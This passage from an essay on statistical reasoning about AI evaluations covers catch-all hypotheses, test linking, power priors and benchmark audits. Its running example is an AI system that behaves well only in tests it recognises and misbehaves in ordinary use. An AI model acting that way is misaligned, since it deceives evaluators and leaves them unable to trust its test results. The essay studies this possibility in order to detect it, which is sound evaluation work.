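The theory does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine its priors either. That is a fair reply, but the evaluator still has to get the number from outside the theory.

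### Keeping something in reserve

Another approach is to admit from the start that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) add a catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the listed hypotheses is true. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's probability.

Suppose the evaluator had reserved 0.3 for the catch-all. Her beliefs were then 0.49 for sound, 0.21 for careless and 0.3 for something else. She moves 0.175 from the reserve to the new type, which leaves 0.125. Among the three types now on her list, the shares are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.2, as under reverse Bayesianism. But her belief that the system is sound has been 0.49 throughout. The 0.7 was her belief that it was sound given that it was one of the two types she had listed at first.

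Wenmackers and Romeijn would not put a number on the reserve, since nobody has a basis for one. They also leave open how probable any piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. So the evaluator can compare the listed hypotheses with each other but can't say how probable any of them is outright.

Their approach is more informative about old evidence. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five test positive. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. Five positives then have a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a clean kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a dirty one, so the results overwhelmingly favour a dirty kitchen over a clean one. She then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. She gives this hypothesis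 the prior she thinks it should have had before the first dish, and updates it on the five results she already has, without testing another dish. If all three priors are equal, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

This is useful to anyone with saved test results, but it is risky because a hypothesis invented after the fact can fit those results perfectly. "The system misbehaves in exactly scenarios 3, 18, 40 and 77" gives the evaluator's first batch a probability of 1. Only a tiny prior offsets that perfect fit, and 100 scenarios allow about 3.9 million hypotheses of this form. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) points out that the proposal also loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

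Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls make sense to the person who holds them. "None of the above" seems to require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which that person lacks. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. An evaluator can probably make sense of "some fault I haven't thought of", but she will struggle to say how likely a system with such a fault would be to pass the test.

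### Which ratio to keep

Both proposals keep the probability ratios between old hypotheses. Mahtani (2020) shows in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* why this can be ambiguous. You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and raise the probability that the singer is a tenant.

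In another case, you believe a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails must stay at 1/2 each, so the probability of a lion falls. The two cases have the same formal structure, since you knew of only one way for the singer to be a tenant and only one way for the coin to land tails, but they require opposite answers. Keeping every old ratio would be even worse, because it would give the new possibility a probability of zero.

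The evaluator has the same problem twice. Before the discovery, the systems that behaved well in tests were the sound ones, and the systems that misbehaved in ordinary use were the careless ones. The new type behaves well in tests but misbehaves in ordinary use, so good test behaviour no longer implies that a system is sound, and misbehaviour in ordinary use no longer implies that it is careless. If she gives the new type a probability of 0.2, she has at least three ways to be conservative.

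| What she keeps fixed | Sound | Careless | Good only in recognised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound to careless, at 7 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| "Behaves well in tests", at 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Misbehaves in ordinary use", at 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Which row is right depends on where the evaluator got her numbers. If she knows that 70% of comparable systems behave well in tests, the new type's probability must come out of that 70%, as Stonehenge's came out of tails. If she knows from incident records that 30% of them misbehave in use, she has found another explanation for some of those incidents, and she needn't change her belief that the system is sound. The top row suits an evaluator who judged the sound and careless types separately and now adds a third.

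Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on the attitudes a person already had towards a possibility that had never crossed her mind. A guest on a first visit to a communal house would hardly be surprised to learn of another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished. The evaluator could ask how surprised she would have been, a year ago, to hear of a system that behaved well only in tests. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to these cases by separating two stages. People first revise what they are aware of and only then extend their beliefs, and reverse Bayesianism concerns the second stage. This seems a sensible way to organise the problem, but the evaluator still has to decide how the new possibility relates to her old categories.

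### What happens to the old passes

Suppose the evaluator began with equal beliefs in "sound" and "careless". Sound systems pass the old suite with probability 0.98 and careless ones with probability 0.42, so one pass raised her belief in "sound" to 0.7. A system that behaves well only in tests it recognises would also pass with probability 0.98. The pass therefore still favours sound over careless by 7 to 3, but it doesn't favour sound over the new type.

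If she thinks she should have given the new type a probability of 0.2 before the pass, taken equally from the other two, then updating on the pass gives 0.52 for sound, 0.22 for careless and 0.26 for the new type. The ratio of sound to careless is the same as before, because adding the new type doesn't change how probable a pass is for a sound system or for a careless one.

The gap widens with further passes. After ten independent passes, her original list would have given soundness a probability of 99.98%. With the new type on the list at the same initial 0.2, soundness gets 66.7%. Almost all the rest goes to the new type, and further passes on the old suite will not change the two-to-one odds between them. If she instead waits until after the ten passes to give the new type 0.2, she is reasoning as if she had started it at 11%.

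Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratio between the probabilities of "sound" and "careless" need not stay the same. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her entering your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This gives you a new explanation for what you saw, so an affair becomes less probable relative to a warm friendship.

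The evaluator's old ratio can change for a similar reason. Suppose it occurs to her that careless mistakes mostly come late in long jobs, and that all the old scenarios were short. She had never considered that length could matter. She now raises her probability that a careless system would have passed from 0.42 to 0.70. The pass then favours soundness by only 7 to 5, and on her original list of two types her belief in soundness falls from 0.70 to 0.58. A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that she first became aware of length, with no effect on the ratio, and then learned something about it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happened at the supposed second step. On their view, the ratio should stay fixed only when the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison.

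The unlisted behaviour may also turn up in the system under assessment, in which case the result is evidence as well as a source of new ideas. Suppose the system fails the new suite, and that the probability of failing is 0.02 for sound systems, 0.58 for careless ones and 0.9 for the new type. Starting from priors of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.2, she gets posteriors of 3%, 42% and 54%. As with a suspected grading fault, she counts the result twice if the failure itself led her to choose the prior of 0.2 for the new type. Sometimes a discovery rules out an old possibility altogether, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to allow for this.

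No agreed rule settles these questions. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew examines the standard arguments for conditioning on new evidence and finds that they no longer support the same conclusion when applied to awareness growth.

### Carrying the mass over undivided

Belief functions let the evaluator avoid part of the problem. Suppose her old frame had two elements, "sound in tests" and "unsound in tests", and the old pass put a mass of 0.8 on "sound in tests" and the remaining 0.2 on the whole frame. She now splits "sound in tests" into S (sound everywhere) and C (sound only in recognised tests). *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) gives the rule for this refinement: each mass moves undivided to the set of finer possibilities that replaces the old one. The 0.8 goes to {S, C} and the 0.2 stays on the whole frame, which are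 the same masses she would have assigned if C had been on her list from the start.

A Bayesian who assigns 0.7 to "sound in tests" has to divide it between S and C, even if she knows nothing that favours one division over another. Denœux shows how much a seemingly neutral equal split depends on the list of possibilities. If she starts with 1/2 for each of the two old elements, then splits "sound in tests" into S and C and makes all three possibilities equal, "unsound in tests" drops to 1/3, even though she has learned nothing about systems that are unsound in tests. She could keep that element at 1/2 and give S and C 1/4 each, but those quarters would still be a guess. Leaving the mass undivided avoids this guess, and the mass stays the same if she later splits C according to which cues a system recognises.

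This works only because she described the old element by what the test had observed. If she had called the two elements "safe in ordinary use" and "unsafe in ordinary use", and put the 0.8 on "safe", C would have been split from "unsafe". The same procedure would then have left 0.8 on S, even though the pass did not justify it. She still had to choose between the rows of the table, but she did so earlier, when she worded the frame.

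If her old elements were "sound everywhere" and "unsound in tests", C fits inside neither, so the rule for refinement doesn't apply. Denœux warns that a frame may not be complete, and notes that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw a scenario. When C fits neither element, she has to go back to what the pass showed. It counted against "unsound in tests" with a strength of 0.8, so in the larger frame it supports everything else, which is {S, C}. In the old frame, evidence against one element was also evidence for the other, so she couldn't tell from a record of only "0.8 for sound" whether the evidence was for "sound everywhere" or against "unsound in tests".

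She must still decide whether to approve the system. Suppose approving a sound system is worth 1, approving any other is worth −4, and refusing is worth 0. Approval is worth −4 if she values each mass at the worst outcome it allows, and +1 if she values each at the best. The belief function doesn't determine which valuation she should use, so she needs a further rule about how cautious to be.

Approval is worthwhile only if the probability of S is above 0.8. No row in the table reaches that, so at these stakes she can refuse without deciding which ratio to keep. If the loss from a bad approval were only 1.5, the threshold would be 0.6. She would then approve under the bottom row and refuse under the other two, so her decision would depend on where her original 0.7 came from.

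## Statistical models that link an old suite to a new one

The evaluator found 9 cases of misbehaviour in 200 old scenarios and 20 in 100 redesigned ones. If she knew how to convert a score on one suite into a score on the other, she could use the old results without treating the suites as the same. Building such a conversion is called linking. Statisticians developed it for educational tests, where examiners keep replacing the questions but still want to compare this year's students with earlier ones.

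### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American schoolchildren to track how achievement changes over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes 1986 reading results that appeared to show a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. The fall among 17-year-olds was about as large as two years of normal growth.

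Officials did not believe the drop in reading scores. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that scores in other subjects looked normal, and that neither state officials nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar decline. NAEP staff even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the children. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. But both the test and the children taking it had changed, and they could not estimate the effect of the test changes from the data they had.

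*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an outside panel blamed the test for the apparent decline in scores. The panel noted that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and included more background questions. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, because tougher graduation rules may have briefly driven weaker students out of school. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented because she thought the decline was real and that the move away from phonics had contributed to it.

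Settling this required new data, so in 1988 NAEP gave some students the 1984 test and others the 1986 test. If the tests are assigned at random, the two groups read equally well on average, and a difference between their scores measures the effect of changing the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores fell by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, and that in 1988 students scored 8 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 test. Then 8 of the 10 points came from changing the test and 2 from a real decline, provided that the change had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

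*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the new results and found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large fall in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues gave the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure" and recommended that NAEP use new items to measure long-range trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

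Comparing two whole forms gives the combined effect of all their differences, but not how much each one contributed. Officials continued to leave the 1986 results out of their trend reports because they did not fully understand them. An AI evaluator who moves old items into a new harness should expect the same difficulty, since an item may work differently there even if its wording is identical.

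NAEP responded by using separate assessments for separate purposes. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, explains that the main assessment could follow changes in teaching, while a second kept the same booklets and procedures year after year. When NAEP updated the second assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the results differed by just a few points. AI evaluators have an advantage in such comparisons because they can give both suites to the same saved model, which learns nothing from the first that could help it with the second.

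### Item response theory

A parallel run shows how two forms compare for the people who took both, or for similar groups. Item response theory extends the comparison to others. In one common version, the probability that a person or an AI model succeeds on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. A highly discriminating item is good at separating models whose ability is near its difficulty, but it provides little information about models far above or below that level.

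Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a matter of choice. We can set the old suite's difficulty to 0 and assume, for simplicity, that a is 1 and that all items in a suite are equally difficult. The log-odds of success then equal ability minus difficulty. If an anchor model, one run on both suites, scores 60% on the old suite, its ability is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If it scores 40% on the new suite, its log-odds there are −0.405, so the new suite's difficulty is 0.405 − (−0.405) = 0.81. A second model that scores 50% on the new suite has log-odds of 0 there, so its ability is also 0.81. Its expected score on the old suite is 1/(1 + exp(−0.81)), or about 69%.

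When *a* is fixed at 1, this multiplies the odds of success on the new suite by 2.25. The result differs from adding the anchor's 20-point gap to every score, especially near the ends of the scale.

| Score on the new suite | Old equivalent, by item response theory | Old equivalent, adding 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | Over 100% |

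One anchor gives only a rough link. If each suite has 100 items and the outcomes are independent, the 95% range for the new difficulty is about 0.25 to 1.38, and the old-suite equivalent, estimated at 69%, could be anywhere from 56% to 80%. One anchor is also not enough to estimate the new suite's discrimination, a, which takes at least two anchors of different ability. The same two anchor scores would imply an old-suite equivalent of 65% if a were 2 on the new suite and 77% if it were 0.5.

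An old suite and a new one cannot be linked without an anchor. If one group of models is tested on the old suite and a different group on the new one, low scores on the new suite could mean that its items are harder or that the models are weaker, and more testing of the same kind would not show which.

The formula also works for misbehaviour if ability is replaced by the system's tendency to misbehave, and difficulty by how weakly a scenario provokes misbehaviour. If the evaluator is sure that her system did not change, she can use it as the anchor. Its odds of misbehaving were 9/191 on the old suite and 20/80 on the new one, an increase by a factor of 5.3. For another system that misbehaves in 10% of the new scenarios, the link predicts about 2% on the old ones. But nine cases are too few for a precise conversion. Even if the 10% is exact, the 95% range for that prediction is 0.9% to 4.6%.

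### Putting AI benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this formula to whole benchmarks. It gives each AI model a single capability value, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so every remaining model links at least four.

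WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, sets the zero and unit of the scale, with its difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which leaves little room for improvement. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%. Linking therefore lets researchers track progress after older tests have stopped distinguishing between models.

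The paper calls WinoGrande the "anchor", although it is the models tested on several benchmarks that link the benchmarks together. When the researchers used other benchmarks to fix the scale, the estimates hardly changed. This is a useful check on the computation but a weak one on the assumptions, since shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the predicted scores the same. In a more informative check, the researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the annual improvement of the leading models. The median estimate was 0.54 units, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

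The researchers also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well. The choice affects converted scores, however. Two straight lines with the same slope would give the right-hand column of the table above. The two columns nearly agree at 50%, but a score of 10% on the new suite converts to either 20% or 30% on the old one, depending on which version is used, and these data give little reason to prefer one.

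The newest benchmarks have the least reliable links. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. An evaluator who has just built a difficult suite has the same problem, and adding some easier items would help her more than testing another model that fails nearly everything.

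The set-up can also distort the scale. Many scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different software. When a model had scores from several settings, the researchers took the highest, so a model that people had tried in more settings had more chances of a high score.

The test mentioned earlier, of benchmark-specific training and selective reporting, used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that those with and without developers' published results would be about equally hard. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers had published, which is two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about 22% of the time on average. A method this noisy could easily miss a real advantage of a few months.

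It also has trouble with sudden changes in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also showed an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so a bend in a linked trend is only a reason to investigate.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) plan to keep changing the tasks in *xbench*, which tests AI agents on professional work such as finding candidates for a job. Linking the old and new tests is harder here because companies withdraw old versions of their agents, which then can't take the new tests. The tasks also depend on live websites, so even an unchanged task may get easier or harder.

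To find out whether item response theory could cope, Chen and colleagues applied it to OpenCompass, a leaderboard that has replaced its questions every one to three months since February 2024. The raw scores from different dates were not comparable, but the estimated abilities rose fairly steadily, with a rapid rise for Google's Gemini models after October 2024. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the method. It is weak support, because everyone already expected models to improve, and a link that exaggerated how much harder each new set of questions was would also produce a rising line. A better test would be to hide an old model's score on a newer set and see whether the link predicts it. (They also describe items with high discrimination as having a gentler slope, but their own formula gives these items a steeper one.)

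### Anchors that change

Everything so far assumes that the difficulty of the anchors stays the same. NAEP's science test included a question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. Its wording did not change, but it became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news. Kolen cites this case to show that the difficulty of a test can change even when its questions do not. If NAEP's results had depended heavily on that question, the effect of news coverage would have looked like better science teaching.

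For AI models, the equivalent is a leaked item. Suppose an evaluator links two suites through 20 old items kept in the new one. A new model would get 60% of them right without the leak, but it gets 80% because some were in its training data. It gets 40% on the fresh items, none of which it trained on. The evaluator overestimates the model's ability and therefore the difficulty of the fresh items, which she puts at 1.79 instead of 0.81. She then converts a later model's 50% on the fresh items to 86% on the old suite instead of 69%, even if that model never trained on a leaked item.

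She can look for such problems by estimating the link several times, leaving out a different anchor each time. If nine anchors imply a shift of about 0.8 and one implies 2, the odd one is worth checking. But if most of the old items leaked, the leaked anchors may agree with each other, and the clean ones will look like the exceptions.

A Bayesian evaluator can use the old estimate of an item's difficulty as a prior and update it with the new results. Suppose the old estimate is 0, with a standard error of 0.2, and the estimate from the new data, linked through other items, is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. If she assumes that the item's difficulty cannot have changed, the combined estimate is 0.16. If she allows for drift with a standard deviation of 0.5 between versions, the combined estimate is 0.52. She therefore needs a defensible figure for drift, which she could get from items whose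 difficulty she has measured across several earlier revisions.

Sometimes the honest decision is to end the series. Haertel describes how NAEP could not link its first writing assessment, from 1969–70, to the one in 1984. NAEP later dropped science from the long-term trend because the questions were seriously out of date and nobody knew how to create comparable replacements. The mathematics objectives from 1970 included computation with a slide rule. Replacing slide-rule questions with calculator questions might have kept the average difficulty constant, but the test would have measured a different skill.

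### Different models, different difficulties

Using a single number for ability implies that a harder suite is harder for every model. For example, an old suite might be half coding and half image interpretation. Model A gets 80% on the coding and 40% on the images, and model B gets the reverse, so both score 60%. The new suite contains only coding items, of the same difficulty as before. It looks easier than the old suite if A is the anchor and harder if B is. Averaging the two estimates gives a result that is wrong for both models.

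The Rosetta Stone data show this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single scale explained 81% of the variation on average. The scale is good enough to describe the general progress of AI, but it could badly mislead a company choosing between two models for one job.

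Statisticians describe such cases as interactions between items and test-takers. An extra term for each pairing of a model and an item raises or lowers that model's chance of success on that item. A separate term for every pairing would fit any results and predict nothing, so useful versions share terms across models or items, for example through a second ability for coding. The mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend, which estimate ability and difficulty together, can include such terms if there are enough data.

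Differential item functioning occurs when a test item works differently for two groups of equal ability. Testers must match the groups on ability because a group that is weaker overall may do worse on an item for that reason alone. Whole tests can also treat groups differently. Kolen compares the gap between male and female students on NAEP's two science assessments in 1996, in units of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among mid-scoring students aged about 13, male students led by 0.34 units on the long-term trend assessment but only 0.13 on the main one. He suggests that the trend assessment's greater use of multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason. The two assessments also sampled students differently, but if the tests themselves caused the difference between the gaps, a score conversion based on male students would be wrong for female students.

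Suppose an evaluator translates her items from English into Welsh, and every model's log-odds of success fall by 0.8 on every item. The items may have become harder, or the models may be weaker in Welsh. Both explanations predict the same scores, so she needs outside evidence to separate them, such as the scores of people fluent in both languages. The models' scores can still reveal items that depart from the general pattern. If the log-odds fall by 2 on one item and by 0.8 on the rest, that item may contain a mistranslation or a pun that only works in English.

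In tests of misbehaviour, interactions between system and suite may be what the evaluator wants to find. Suppose she removes the cues that suggest a test, and one system misbehaves in 2% of scenarios both before and after the change, while another, which behaves well only when it recognises a test, goes from 2% to 40%. Both had the same old score, so no formula can predict their new scores from the old score alone. If she links the suites using only systems like the first, she will conclude that removing the cues made no difference. If she uses a mixture of the two types, she will get an average shift that fits neither and may hide the fact that some systems behave well only in tests they recognise.

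### Giving old results part of their weight

An evaluator without suitable anchors may still believe that the old results tell her something about the new suite. Partial pooling lets the old results influence the new estimate without treating both suites as one. A simple form of it, the power prior, raises the old likelihood to a power between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × (old likelihood)^power × new likelihood.

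In the running example, the old likelihood is θ⁹(1−θ)¹⁹¹. Raising it to the power 0.25 gives θ^2.25 (1−θ)^47.75, which is equivalent to seeing 2.25 cases of misbehaviour in 50 old scenarios. Combining this with the uniform prior and the 20 cases in 100 new scenarios gives a Beta(23.25, 128.75) posterior, with a mean of 15.3%.

| Power | Old scenarios count as | Estimated rate on the new suite | Chance of exactly 20 cases in 100, predicted from the old results |
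|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 200 | 9.9% | 0.002% |

These estimates all apply to the redesigned scenarios, not the original recipe. The power prior resembles discounting a belief function, but it still produces an ordinary probability distribution.

The best justification for a particular power is a record of earlier revisions. Suppose that when the evaluator's institute revised similar suites in the past, the log-odds of misbehaviour changed by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.6, after allowing for chance, and went up as often as down. The variance due to revision is then 0.36. The sampling variance of the old result is about 1/9 + 1/191 = 0.116. A reasonable power is roughly the sampling variance divided by the sum of the two:

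0.116 / (0.116 + 0.36) = 0.24.

The formula also shows why a fixed fraction can be a poor choice. With 2,000 old scenarios and the same rate of misbehaviour, the sampling variance would be a tenth as large and the power would fall to 0.03, so the old results would count as about 63 new scenarios. They would never count as more than about 65, however many old scenarios she had run, because running more does not reduce the uncertainty about how the revision affected behaviour. With a fixed power of 0.25, the 2,000 scenarios would have counted as 500 and far outweighed the new results.

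Even the 0.24 is doubtful. The log-odds rose by 1.67 in the redesign, about 2.3 times the standard deviation expected from earlier revisions and sampling error combined. This revision was probably unlike the earlier ones, which is a reason to give the old results less weight.

She could also estimate the power from the data. The last column of the table counts strongly against full pooling, but it favours 0.05 over 0 by only two to one. A single revision provides only one observation of how far the rate can move, so it can't determine the power precisely. With results from several revised suites, she could fit a hierarchical model, which gives each suite its own rate and directly estimates how much the rates vary between suites.

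If she chooses the power after seeing both results, she can get almost any answer from 9.9% to 20.6%. Someone who picks 0.25 because 15% looks like a sensible middle figure has chosen the conclusion first. Publishing the results for several powers would at least let readers see how much the answer depends on the choice. If she would approve the system at 10% and reject it at 20%, her choice of power can determine whether it is approved, and she should defend that choice openly.

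A power is also unsuitable when she knows what changed. If the old grader caught only one case in four, she can correct the old likelihood for the missed cases. The two suites together then give an estimate of about 20%, with a narrower range than the new suite gives alone. No power can produce that result, because a lower power reduces the influence of the faulty count, but any that remains still pulls the estimate towards 4.5%. If the provider replaced the system between the suites, the power should depend on how much successive versions usually differ, whatever happened to the scenarios.

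If the new scenarios differ only in offering stronger temptations, she can measure the effect by running other systems on both suites. Suppose the odds of misbehaviour rise about fourfold in each of several systems. Her own system misbehaved in 9 of 200 cases on the old suite, so the same increase in odds would give a rate of about 16% on the new one, and 20 cases in 100 would be no surprise. She could then convert the old results and use them, allowing for error in the factor, which she has estimated from data instead of guessing a power.

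## The same systems on changed tasks

An evaluator can measure how much a redesign changes scores by running the same systems on the old and new suites. Several research groups have published such comparisons, some after correcting faulty items in a benchmark and others after writing new items by the original method. Because the systems stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the tasks.

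### Corrected items

WorkBench tests whether an agent can do office work. It has 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox and a customer database, and the grader compares the final state of the databases with the correct one. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected the benchmark and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completes 98%.

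Many of the faults in the old tasks penalised agents that had followed their instructions. Some prompts used "more than" where the answer key was written for "less than". Ten email tasks displayed each line break as a backslash and an "n", so an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten.

Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 in the same way on both versions to measure the effect of the corrections. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. The standard error of the difference is at most 2.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording or the answer key changed in 56 tasks (8%). Including tasks affected by looser grading and repairs to the customer data, the total is between 90 and 95 (about 14%). Eight points is about 55 tasks, so GPT-4 apparently gained on more than half of the affected tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the other tasks, because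 Styles and Miller also rewrote the tool descriptions, which the agent sees in every task.

GPT-4 was no more capable on the second version than on the first, but its score rose by 14 points. Eight of those points came from the corrections, and six probably came from newer software for running the agent. Subtracting all 14 from the 55-point rise since 2024 (from 43% to 98%) leaves 41 points, a better estimate of the gap between the two models. Styles and Miller point out that even this may be too high, because the tasks have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them.

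OpenAI decided to abandon the SWE-bench Verified benchmark rather than repair it. The benchmark consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not request.

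The 59.4% applies to problems that were difficult for o3, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A higher score might not have reflected better programming either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. Passing such a problem is better evidence that the model has seen the solution than that it programs well.

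OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be. Even on the lower estimate, a model that failed every broken task could have scored at most 73%, so at least seven points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. Neither audit includes a model's score on repaired tasks, so they show that the published scores are unreliable but not what the scores should have been.

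### Which items get checked

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores before and after an audit in which physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, they repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Since nearly all the problems remained, most of the rise must come from the repairs.

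The score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam also rose, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but here the reviewers had removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model gave about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the removal and slightly fewer, about 91 out of 116, after it. Removing faulty questions is legitimate, but the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs, so any undeserved passes stayed in.

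This way of choosing questions also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals, whose failures were not checked in the same way. The order of GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three main models, stayed the same on four benchmarks and changed on two, with GPT-5.6-Sol moving into first place on both. On one of these, PHYBench, it went from last to first. Selection can't fully explain that change, because the original grader had often rejected formulas algebraically equal to the reference answer.

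Other revisions have the same weakness. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, started from questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly. According to its documentation, the whole benchmark's error rate is still unmeasured.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much the direction of the corrections can matter. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one classifier could not identify in any of 324 crops. Images selected this way are more likely to be mislabelled. Among the original ImageNet test images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the images.

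Guo rescored 103 models on about half of ImageNet-Hard, using labels from people who re-examined the images. When either the old or the new labels counted as correct, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only the new labels counted, its score on the images that had a new label rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because the object in the old label wasn't in the picture. The lenient rule could only raise scores, and it greatly overstated how much the old labels had lowered the model's score.

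### Fresh items from the old recipe

An evaluator who suspects that a suite has leaked, or that developers have tuned their models to it, can write new items of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image benchmarks. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for selecting them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. The rankings hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

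With 10,000 images, chance explains a difference of only about one point, so Recht and colleagues considered whether years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images or the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images mattered, they built three test sets from the same candidate pool. All the images had passed a manual label check, but the sets differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its category.

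| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

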